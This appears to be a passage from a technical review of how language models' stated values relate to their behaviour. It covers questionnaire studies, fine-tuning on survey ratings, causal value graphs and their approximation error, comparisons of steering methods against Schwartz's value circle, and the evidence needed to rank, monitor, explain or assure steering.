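Questionnaire items often make it obvious what they measure, which may explain why models answer so consistently. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, using eight open models and the everyday questions and replies from *Value Portrait*. They computed the log-probability that each model would write each reply, then averaged these over the replies linked to each value.

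Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on reply probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.3 with either version. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item measured explained 53 per cent of the variance in a model's answers, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. It explained about 4 per cent of the variance in the reply probabilities, which is what chance would give.

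Song and colleagues asked the models which value each item measured. The models did well on the questionnaires (an average F1 of about 0.7) but very poorly on the everyday replies (0.09). Rewriting the questionnaire items to hide their purpose made the answers less consistent. This effect was clear for a personality questionnaire but weaker for the value questionnaire, where it could be due to chance.

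Song and colleagues gave seven of the models demographic personas, such as a man or a left-wing voter, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between human groups. The questionnaire shifts resembled the human differences, with an average cosine of 0.60, but the shifts in reply probabilities didn't, with an average of −0.03. Graphs like Kang and colleagues' rely on role prompts and questionnaires, so such a graph could predict the questionnaire scores for a new role and still fail to predict what the model writes.

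People's questionnaire scores predicted which of the everyday replies they identified with, so the replies do carry information about values. But the comparison with models isn't quite even, because people rated the replies, whereas the models' scores came from the probability of writing them word for word, which also depends on style. Song and colleagues describe their measure as lying between a questionnaire and free writing. Their results show that questionnaires predict reply probabilities poorly, but not how well those probabilities predict what models say in open-ended conversations.

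More specific questions may predict behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on a risky card game, giving in to social pressure, honesty about confidence and implicit bias. They compared broad personality items with items about the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.22 in the card game, 0.47 under social pressure and 0.67 on honesty. The best personality traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07. On implicit bias, the correlation for the specific items was −0.59, so a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more biased answers.

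A model's answers may correlate with its behaviour within one conversation because a disposition shapes both, or because the earlier answers lead the model to act consistently with them. Putting the questions and the task in separate conversations rules out the second explanation. When they were separated, the correlation disappeared for social pressure but remained for honesty and implicit bias. Giving the models personas made their answers more stable between conversations but didn't restore the correlation with behaviour.

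Even specific questions don't always predict behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into practical scenarios and compared 25 models on four traits. A model's rank on the statements often didn't predict its rank in the scenarios. Self-reports can still contain some information. GPT-4o, for example, could roughly report the decision weights that had been instilled in it.

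### Training on survey answers

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) changed models' survey answers by training and then measured behaviour elsewhere. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, they wrote 594 statements about Schwartz's ten values. One of the Achievement statements, for example, is about setting oneself demanding goals and working hard to reach them. The researchers proceeded as follows for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

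1. Record how the model rates each statement from 1 to 6.
2. Change the ratings for one value to 1 and leave the others as they were.
3. Fine-tune the model on these ratings, with a separate copy for each value.
4. Fine-tune a control copy on the same prompts with the original ratings.
5. Compare the copies on new statements and on moral judgments.

On new statements about the target value, the average rating fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for the other values moved by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The moral judgments came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one post, the writer refused to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to Security should be more likely to judge the writer at fault.

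To measure this, the researchers added up the changes in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts. The verdict expected after training has a weight of 1, the opposite verdict −1, and the remaining one 0.5. If "at fault" rises from 30 to 40 per cent, "not at fault" falls from 60 to 45 and "neutral" rises from 10 to 15, the gain is 10 + 15 + 2.5 = 27.5 points. These are the average gains:

| Value lowered | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
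|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Training on survey ratings can therefore change judgments in a different format. Five of the seven values showed significant gains in all three models. Raising a value to 6 had much weaker effects, perhaps because most ratings were already high. In text-based adventure games, lowering Achievement reduced the game scores of all three models, but lowering Power had mixed effects.

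Conformity is the exception, because its survey ratings fell but the judgments didn't change to match. Nie and colleagues noticed that most Conformity statements were about following rules and showing restraint, while those for other values were more often about pursuing something. When GPT-4o rewrote the Conformity statements in more active terms, all three gains became positive, between 2.0 and 3.6 points. Rewriting the Universalism statements in the opposite way changed Qwen's gain from 14.6 to −11.8. The effect of lowering a value therefore depends on which statements the researcher uses.

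The control copy rules out effects of fine-tuning in general, but not every side effect of training on low ratings. If the low ratings only make a model harsher, and "at fault" is the expected verdict in most Security posts, the model would show a gain on Security without giving that value less weight. Researchers could check this by scoring the Security copy on posts about other values, and by looking separately at the posts where a harsher model would give the unexpected verdict.

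### What training shows that a correlation doesn't

The value-action gap compares the levels of two measurements, whereas a causal arrow means that changing one thing changes another. A model might rate Security at only 2 out of 6 and still give cautious advice 90 per cent of the time, which is a large gap. If lowering the rating to 1 also reduces cautious advice to 70 per cent, the arrow may well be right. A score and a behaviour can also correlate strongly just because the same roles change both.

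Huang and colleagues found a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and choices. But when they told four models to choose the option that best fitted a named value, the models did so 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The models succeeded only slightly less often when told to act as a person who held the value. Prompts can therefore control these choices well, even though the questionnaire predicts them poorly. The high success rate may only show that the models recognise the right option and follow instructions.

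Nie and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for a causal effect, because the trained copy and the control differ only in the ratings they learned. It shows that the ratings in the training data changed the judgments, but not that the effect passed through the model's survey answers or a disposition behind them. Training could have changed the answers and the judgments separately. Training also kept the other values' ratings fixed, so any effect that normally runs from Security through Conformity to the judgment would be at least partly missing. Steering Security without holding the other values fixed could give a different result.

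Other kinds of training can change scores and behaviour in unrelated ways. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both the questionnaire profile and the reply probabilities changed, but the two sets of changes had an average cosine similarity of −0.10. The changes in questionnaire scores would not have helped predict which values became more prominent in the replies.

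### COUPLE: a causal model used to write text

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces COUPLE, a method that uses a structural causal model linking values to behaviour. It aims to write replies that match a target value profile, such as Self-Direction 5 and Conformity 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the model, the values and the question determine short "value concepts", such as "express personal identity freely", and the concepts and the question determine the reply.

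Suppose a model has defended school uniforms on grounds of tradition, and the target profile puts Self-Direction first. COUPLE works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the value concepts from the original reply and infers the value scores behind them.
2. The program replaces those scores with the target scores.
3. A language model writes new concepts to fit the target, then a new reply that keeps features of the original such as its style. The new reply now argues for letting pupils choose their clothes.

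The researchers specified this graph themselves rather than inferring it from data, and its equations are prompts to a language model. The third step contains a second graph, whose undirected links label pairs of values as compatible, opposed or unrelated. COUPLE prompts the language model to work out these relationships. The whole structure describes how COUPLE writes a reply, not how a model's own values affect its behaviour.

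COUPLE does produce text that better matches the target scores. On opinion questions with GPT-4.1-mini, a judge's scores for its replies differed from the targets by an average of 1.43 points, compared with 1.98 for the best alternative. The judge used the same scoring criteria as COUPLE's first step, which may have favoured COUPLE, but human annotators also preferred its replies to those of two simpler methods.

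Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The table shows the average error on the opinion questions.

| Version | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| Without inferring the values behind the original reply | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| Without value concepts | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| Writing from scratch instead of revising a reply | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| Only stating the target scores in the prompt | 2.18 | 1.72 |

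The paper labels the second row "w/o SCM" (without the structural causal model) and concludes that the causal model is the most critical part. But this version removes a stage of the prompting, so the increase in error shows that the stage is useful without showing that the graph is right. A test of the graph would keep every stage and change the relationships, for example by telling the language model that Security and Tradition are opposed. If the error stayed at 1.43, the correct relationships would have contributed nothing.

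Two small checks in the appendix come closer. In one, the researchers marked values unrelated to the question as important in 100 cases, and the error rose only from 1.28 to 1.33. This fits the graph, which implies that those values don't matter, but the researchers didn't compare it with changing a related value, so it's unclear how large an increase the check could have detected.

In the other check, they removed the concepts related to Achievement, and the replies' average Achievement score fell from 4.18 to 3.36. This supports the arrow from concepts to reply. But if those concepts were the only source of Achievement in the reply, removing them all should have lowered the score to about 2, which is the score for an absent value on COUPLE's scale. The remaining Achievement probably came from the question, the original reply or the other concepts. Neither check tests whether the values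 a model expresses in a questionnaire affect its behaviour.

### A procedure for testing the arrow

Suppose a researcher wants to test an arrow from Security to cautious financial advice.

1. Choose the behaviours before steering anything, and write down the expected direction of each change. Include some behaviours that shouldn't change, such as recipe suggestions. The requests shouldn't name or hint at the value. Ye and colleagues divide tests of language models into structured questions, open-ended conversations and simulations in which the model acts as an agent, and at least one behaviour should come from the last two groups. The 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues scored offer some candidates.

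2. Steer Security with at least two tools, each with a neutral control, and check that the Security score moves. Ask the questionnaire and the requests for advice in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust its advice to its earlier answers.

3. Have a judge score the replies in random order, without seeing the value scores or knowing how the researcher steered the model. The judge should answer a concrete question, such as "Does the reply advise lending the money?" Asking whether the reply expresses Security would only produce another value score. Such labels can also be misleading. Han and colleagues sampled texts from two existing datasets and asked people how well each one matched their own thoughts. Only 5 and 10 per cent of the texts appealed to people who held the value on the label.

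4. Steer other values by a similar amount. If they change the advice just as much, the effect isn't specific to Security.

5. Test whether the effect runs through Security.

For the last step, researchers often compare the effect of steering before and after adjusting for the value score. If steering raises the Security score by a, each point of Security changes the behaviour by b, and steering also changes the behaviour directly by c, then the total effect is c + ab. With a = 0.4 points, b = 30 percentage points and c = 0, steering raises the share of cautious replies by 12 percentage points, all of it through Security.

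But the score is a noisy measure of the disposition. If only 60 per cent of its variance within each condition reflects real differences in Security, the adjustment removes only 60 per cent of the effect. The remaining 4.8 percentage points look like a direct effect, although there is none. Roles that influence both Security and the advice can bias the estimate further, even if the researcher assigned the steering at random.

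A second intervention gives a better test. Suppose a role prompt raises the share of cautious replies from 50 to 62 per cent. The researcher keeps the role and adds a steering direction that returns the Security score to its level before the role prompt. If the effect runs through Security, the share of cautious replies should fall back to about 50 per cent. If it stays near 62, the role probably affects the advice by another route, or the steering direction changed the questionnaire answers without changing the disposition. A return to 50 could also be misleading, because the steering direction might directly make the advice less cautious. The result is more convincing if adjusting an SAE feature and doing a short fine-tuning run also restore the score, and the share of cautious replies returns to about 50 per cent each time.

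## Deciding when an approximate graph is good enough to use

No published value graph predicts every effect of steering, so anyone using one has to decide how much error is acceptable for their purpose. For example, a graph's errors about Tradition don't matter to someone who never steers Tradition and doesn't mind if it changes.

### Error over a stated set of interventions

Scientific models are often useful without being exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for controlling them. Exact causal abstraction requires the translated result of an intervention on the detailed system to equal the simple model's prediction. Beckers and colleagues instead measure how far apart the two are:

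error = the maximum, over allowed interventions, of the average distance between the translated result and the predicted one.

The average is over contexts, which are settings of outside factors such as the role and the question. If the error is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction.

The user chooses both the allowed interventions and the distance. Suppose a graph's forecasts for two values are off by these amounts, in points, averaged over roles:

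| Steered value | Error for Power | Error for Security |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Benevolence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tradition | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If the distance is the larger of the two errors, the graph's error is 0.10 for someone who steers only Achievement and Benevolence. Also steering Tradition raises it to 0.60. But someone who doesn't care about Security can give it zero weight, which brings the error back to 0.10. The average of all six numbers, 0.16, doesn't describe the error well for any of these uses.

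Averaging over contexts can also hide rare, serious errors. A forecast that is off by 0.05 points in every role has the same average error as one that is exact in 95 roles out of 100 and off by a full point in the other five. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define error as the probability that a forecast is off by at least β. With β at 0.5, this error is 0 per cent for the first forecast and 5 per cent for the second.

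The same intervention can also have several versions. Setting a room to 70°F could mean making one corner very hot and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes that very unlikely. Beckers and colleagues therefore weight each version by how likely it is. For a value graph, the versions of "raise Achievement" include different roles, features and instructions, so the graph's error depends on which of these the user will apply.

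*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives an example of a graph that can be used to answer one question but not a closely related one. An analyst groups two insurance plans as "cheap". One company mostly offers the first plan and another mostly offers the second. Over all customers, a cheap plan leads to an accepted claim half the time. That figure doesn't apply to customers of the first company, because for them "cheap" nearly always means the first plan.

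These errors are more informative than the structural intervention distance. Beckers and colleagues object that the distance counts wrong effects without measuring how wrong they are. They also object that it considers only interventions on one variable at a time, so it can miss differences between two graphs that appear only when someone changes several variables together.

If the graph is used to choose between actions, the quality of the choice also matters. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) separates error in the predicted results of interventions from error in the reward. A graph that overestimates every side effect by 0.3 points makes poor forecasts but still ranks the options correctly.

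Researchers should also test the simplified graph, even if they trust the detailed model behind it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that even a strict form of abstraction can turn a model that predicts interventions correctly into one that doesn't.

### Covering fewer inputs more accurately

A graph that passes 70 per cent of its interchange interventions might be mostly right, or completely misleading about the network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and suggest using different graphs for different inputs.

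In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One candidate graph adds the first two numbers and then the third, and others use a different order. Each of these graphs was only partly accurate in the middle layers. A trivial graph, whose single inner variable holds the final sum, is always accurate but doesn't show how the model computes that sum.

The researchers set a required accuracy, such as 95 per cent. A search then assigns as many inputs as possible to the informative graphs and the rest to the trivial graph. The share of inputs with an informative graph measures how strong the explanation is, so researchers can trade coverage against accuracy.

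The gain from combining graphs was clearest on a second task, working out whether each of 64 logical formulas is true. When the required accuracy was 100 per cent, single graphs covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When it was 80 per cent, every graph already covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference.

The coverage figures overstate how many swaps the combined graph can predict, because the search covers only swaps between inputs assigned to the same graph. If 48 of the 64 inputs are split evenly between two graphs, the search covers 1,104 of the 4,032 ordered pairs of different inputs, or 27 per cent. The search also assigns inputs after measuring how well each graph does on them. On a language model, researchers would need a rule for choosing a graph for a new input.

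The same idea could make a mediocre value graph useful. Suppose a graph predicts the right sign in 60 per cent of all cases, but in 85 per cent of those with workplace roles. A company that steers an office assistant could use it for those roles and make no forecast for the others. Because the researcher noticed the 85 per cent figure after looking at the results, they would need to confirm it on new workplace roles.

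### Steering one value and protecting another

Suppose someone wants to make a model more determined without changing its Empathy score. Steering either Achievement or Resilience would do. In the value graph, a path leads from Achievement to Empathy but not from Resilience to Empathy, so the graph favours Resilience. The rates that Kang and colleagues measured for SAE features give a rough idea of how much this choice helps:

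| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of change if the target leads to the protected value | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Chance of change if it doesn't | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Changes avoided per 100 such choices | 28 | 6 |

Whether the choice is worthwhile depends on what the user gives up. Suppose Resilience serves the purpose slightly less well, and a change in Empathy would be as bad as losing 10 units of benefit. In Llama, switching to Resilience is worth losing up to 2.8 units. In Gemma it is worth losing only 0.6, and that difference could be due to chance.

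The graph can also save some testing. In Llama, finding a target that leaves the protected value unchanged would take 3.8 attempts on average among targets that lead to that value in the graph, and 1.9 among targets that don't, if the results for different targets were independent. In Gemma, the graph would reduce the average only from 2.3 to 2.0.

These figures are rough because the rates are averages over many values, count both increases and decreases, and include random changes in the answers. The actual risk to Empathy could be lower for both targets.

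Even so, a 46 per cent chance of change is far too high for anyone who needs Empathy to stay unchanged. They have to steer Resilience and measure Empathy directly. If they see no change beyond the usual noise in 59 independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of change is below 5 per cent, because at a rate of 5 per cent the chance of seeing no change in 59 runs would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need 299 runs without a change.

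Testing ten features and accepting any that pass gives ten chances to accept one by luck, so each feature needs 104 runs to keep the same confidence for the 5 per cent limit. The graph is useful for deciding which targets to test first, but the runs are the basis for trusting the result.

Sometimes no target will pass. For example, when Dang and colleagues steered three models, moving one cultural axis also moved the other, whichever tool they used.

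### Steering well without matching the circle

A method can also move its target value well without matching Schwartz's circle, as Abootorabi and colleagues found when they compared seven steering methods on 20 values. They assembled about 26,000 questions, nearly all based on arguments that people had labelled with values. Each question has one answer that expresses a value and a neutral one. For each value, they used 180 questions to find a steering direction and 20 to test it.

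To compare the directions with the circle, they subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one and computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. Agreement is the rank correlation between these cosines and the similarities that the circle implies. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the answer expressing the target value. These are the results for the base versions of two models:

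| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Agreement | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuned to produce the desired answers* | | | | |
| OPT | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |
| BiPO | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
| *Based on differences in activations* | | | | |
| ODESteer | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| SphericalSteer | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| SAS (uses SAE features) | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
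| CAA (average difference) | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |

Each value has 20 test questions, so one answer changes the average gain by a quarter of a point. In Qwen, the difference between OPT's average gain of 9.6 and SAS's 10.0 is therefore too small to be meaningful, although only SAS matched the circle.

In Llama, the three methods that agreed best with the circle had gains more than twice as large as any other method's, so the paper's summary that the two groups of methods steer comparably well doesn't hold for that model. Methods that match the expected structure better therefore sometimes work better in practice, but not always.

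The best agreement, 0.51, is also modest, since the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the ranking of the cosines. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although they come from only 20 directions. Shuffling the names of the values would give a better test.

The pattern held with new questions and paraphrasing. When Abootorabi and colleagues preferred arguments with a single value label, agreement fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS in Qwen and from 0.22 to 0.12 for the unsteered activations. Some of the original agreement may come from arguments with two neighbouring labels, which would make the directions for those labels more alike.

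The methods also differed in their side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues corrected for some directions being stronger overall and some values being easier to move, then checked whether the remaining effects fell steadily with distance around the circle. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady fall, the methods based on activations scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen, and the tuned methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama, the tuned methods scored below zero, which means that values further round the circle tended to gain more than neighbouring ones.

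Almost any of these methods is therefore good enough for moving one value in Qwen, but a method based on activations is better for forecasting the side effects from the circle. Agreement with the circle predicted how closely side effects followed it, with a correlation of 0.84 over 14 combinations of method and model. The gain on the target value predicted this nearly as well, at 0.78, and 14 cases are too few to distinguish between the two predictors.

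Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the tuned methods find shortcuts that produce the right answer without capturing the value's meaning. They may be right, but the circle is a theory about people, so a direction could fail to fit it and still match how the model works. Deciding whether a direction is a shortcut requires testing the model's internal computation.

### What happens when people's values change

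Psychologists have also tested the circle by intervening on people. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) examined whether changing some values would change others that nobody had mentioned. They used self-confrontation, in which people receive feedback suggesting that they fall short on a value and typically respond by giving it more importance. Unmentioned values with compatible motives also became more important, opposed values became less important, and values a quarter-turn away on the circle stayed the same.

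In four more experiments, the researchers primed values, which means bringing them to mind without trying to change them. Priming security made people cleaner and less curious, and priming self-direction did the reverse. Priming achievement made people do better at a puzzle and help the experimenter less, and priming benevolence had the opposite effects. According to a summary by the Common Cause Foundation, the puzzle experiment involved 112 psychology students, and those primed with benevolence found fewer words than a control group. This suggests that priming benevolence reduced achievement behaviour, which a comparison with the achievement group alone couldn't have shown.

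These results are better evidence for the circle than correlations between questionnaire answers, because the circle correctly predicted the direction of several effects before anyone measured them. But they don't show that one value acts directly on another. Maio and colleagues attribute them to motives, such as self-interest, that several values serve. In a causal graph, the arrows would then run from the motives to the values, and self-confrontation would be a fat-handed intervention on the values.

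The effects may also be short-lived. Bringing a value to mind for a few minutes is different from changing it. Several well-known priming results from that period also later failed to replicate. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 samples of adults and finds that people's values are fairly stable, changing only slightly even through major life events. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about immediate side effects than about lasting ones.

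### Whether a useful graph has to match the mechanism

One view is that a graph needs only to predict well. The gas law makes predictions without describing individual molecules, and the circle predicted the results of experiments on people without describing their mental processes. In Ong and colleagues' measurements, a simple ranking of behaviours by their average change identified the largest side effects better than a forecaster based on the model's activations. On this view, researchers should check a graph's forecasts on new cases, and requiring it to match the mechanism too would exclude useful graphs for no practical gain.

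Defenders of mechanism reply that a good record is evidence only about conditions like those tested. Engineers know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure because molecules take up space and attract one another. Someone who knew only that the law had always worked at ordinary pressure would have no reason to expect the failure. The circle's success can support this side too, if the circle predicts well because it reflects real motives.

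*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* lets researchers specify the range of new conditions an abstraction should handle. An "environment" here is the distribution of outside factors, such as the mix of roles. An exact abstraction has to hold in one environment, while a uniform abstraction has to hold in every possible one, which would take unlimited data to learn. The paper proposes a compromise in which researchers choose a maximum distance from the observed environment and minimise the worst error within that distance.

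Suppose a graph's average error is 0.1 points for workplace roles and 0.4 for family roles. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average error of 0.25. If family roles could make up as much as 80 per cent of use, the worst-case average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. For a product whose users may change, 0.34 is less misleading than 0.25. But it does not cover roles unlike any in the chosen range, and the paper's method assumes no hidden common causes, which is doubtful for value scores.

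Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can sample the new conditions before relying on the graph. If they can, they should test the graph there, whether or not it matches the mechanism. If they can't, for instance because a later version of the model doesn't exist yet, evidence about the mechanism is a better guide than a record of good forecasts. That evidence still doesn't guarantee that the graph will hold, because several graphs may pass the same tests and the new version may work differently inside.

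### Evidence for each use

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Ranking options | In new runs, the options that the graph prefers have fewer harmful side effects, and it ranks them better than shuffled graphs and average changes do |
| Choosing what to monitor | Most real side effects fall on the values that the graph flags |
| Explaining | Interventions inside the model match the graph and contradict its rivals |
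| Assuring safety | Direct tests of the planned intervention put an upper limit on how often harm occurs |

A graph used to rank options has to meet the lowest standard, because even a slightly better ranking is worth having if the graph takes little effort to make and someone checks the chosen option afterwards. The graph doesn't have to get the size of any effect right.

For monitoring, missed effects matter most. Suppose a target has eight successors and eight non-successors. At the Llama rates for SAE features, steering the target changes an average of 5.9 successors (8 × 0.74) and 3.7 non-successors (8 × 0.46). Monitoring only the successors would catch 62 per cent of the changes, compared with 50 per cent for eight values chosen at random. At the Gemma rates, it would catch 53 per cent. Scoring all 17 values is better if resources allow.

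A graph used as an explanation has to match the model's mechanism, even if it already forecasts side effects well. A partial explanation is acceptable if it is reported with the inputs it covers, as in Pîslar and colleagues' method. Others can check a claim such as "this graph describes the computation for 75 per cent of these inputs", whereas "this graph is 70 per cent faithful" doesn't show them where the graph fails.

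Assurance requires the most evidence, and a graph can supply very little of it. The direct tests must use the same model, steering strength and kinds of prompt as the final product, and researchers must repeat them when any of these changes. The acceptable rate of changes to a protected value depends on the scale of use. A system that changes the value in 1 per cent of ten million conversations does so 100,000 times. Random sampling may miss rare conditions in which the harm is severe, so researchers need to search for those deliberately. They can use the graph to choose where to start, for example with roles that strongly affect the protected value's direct causes.
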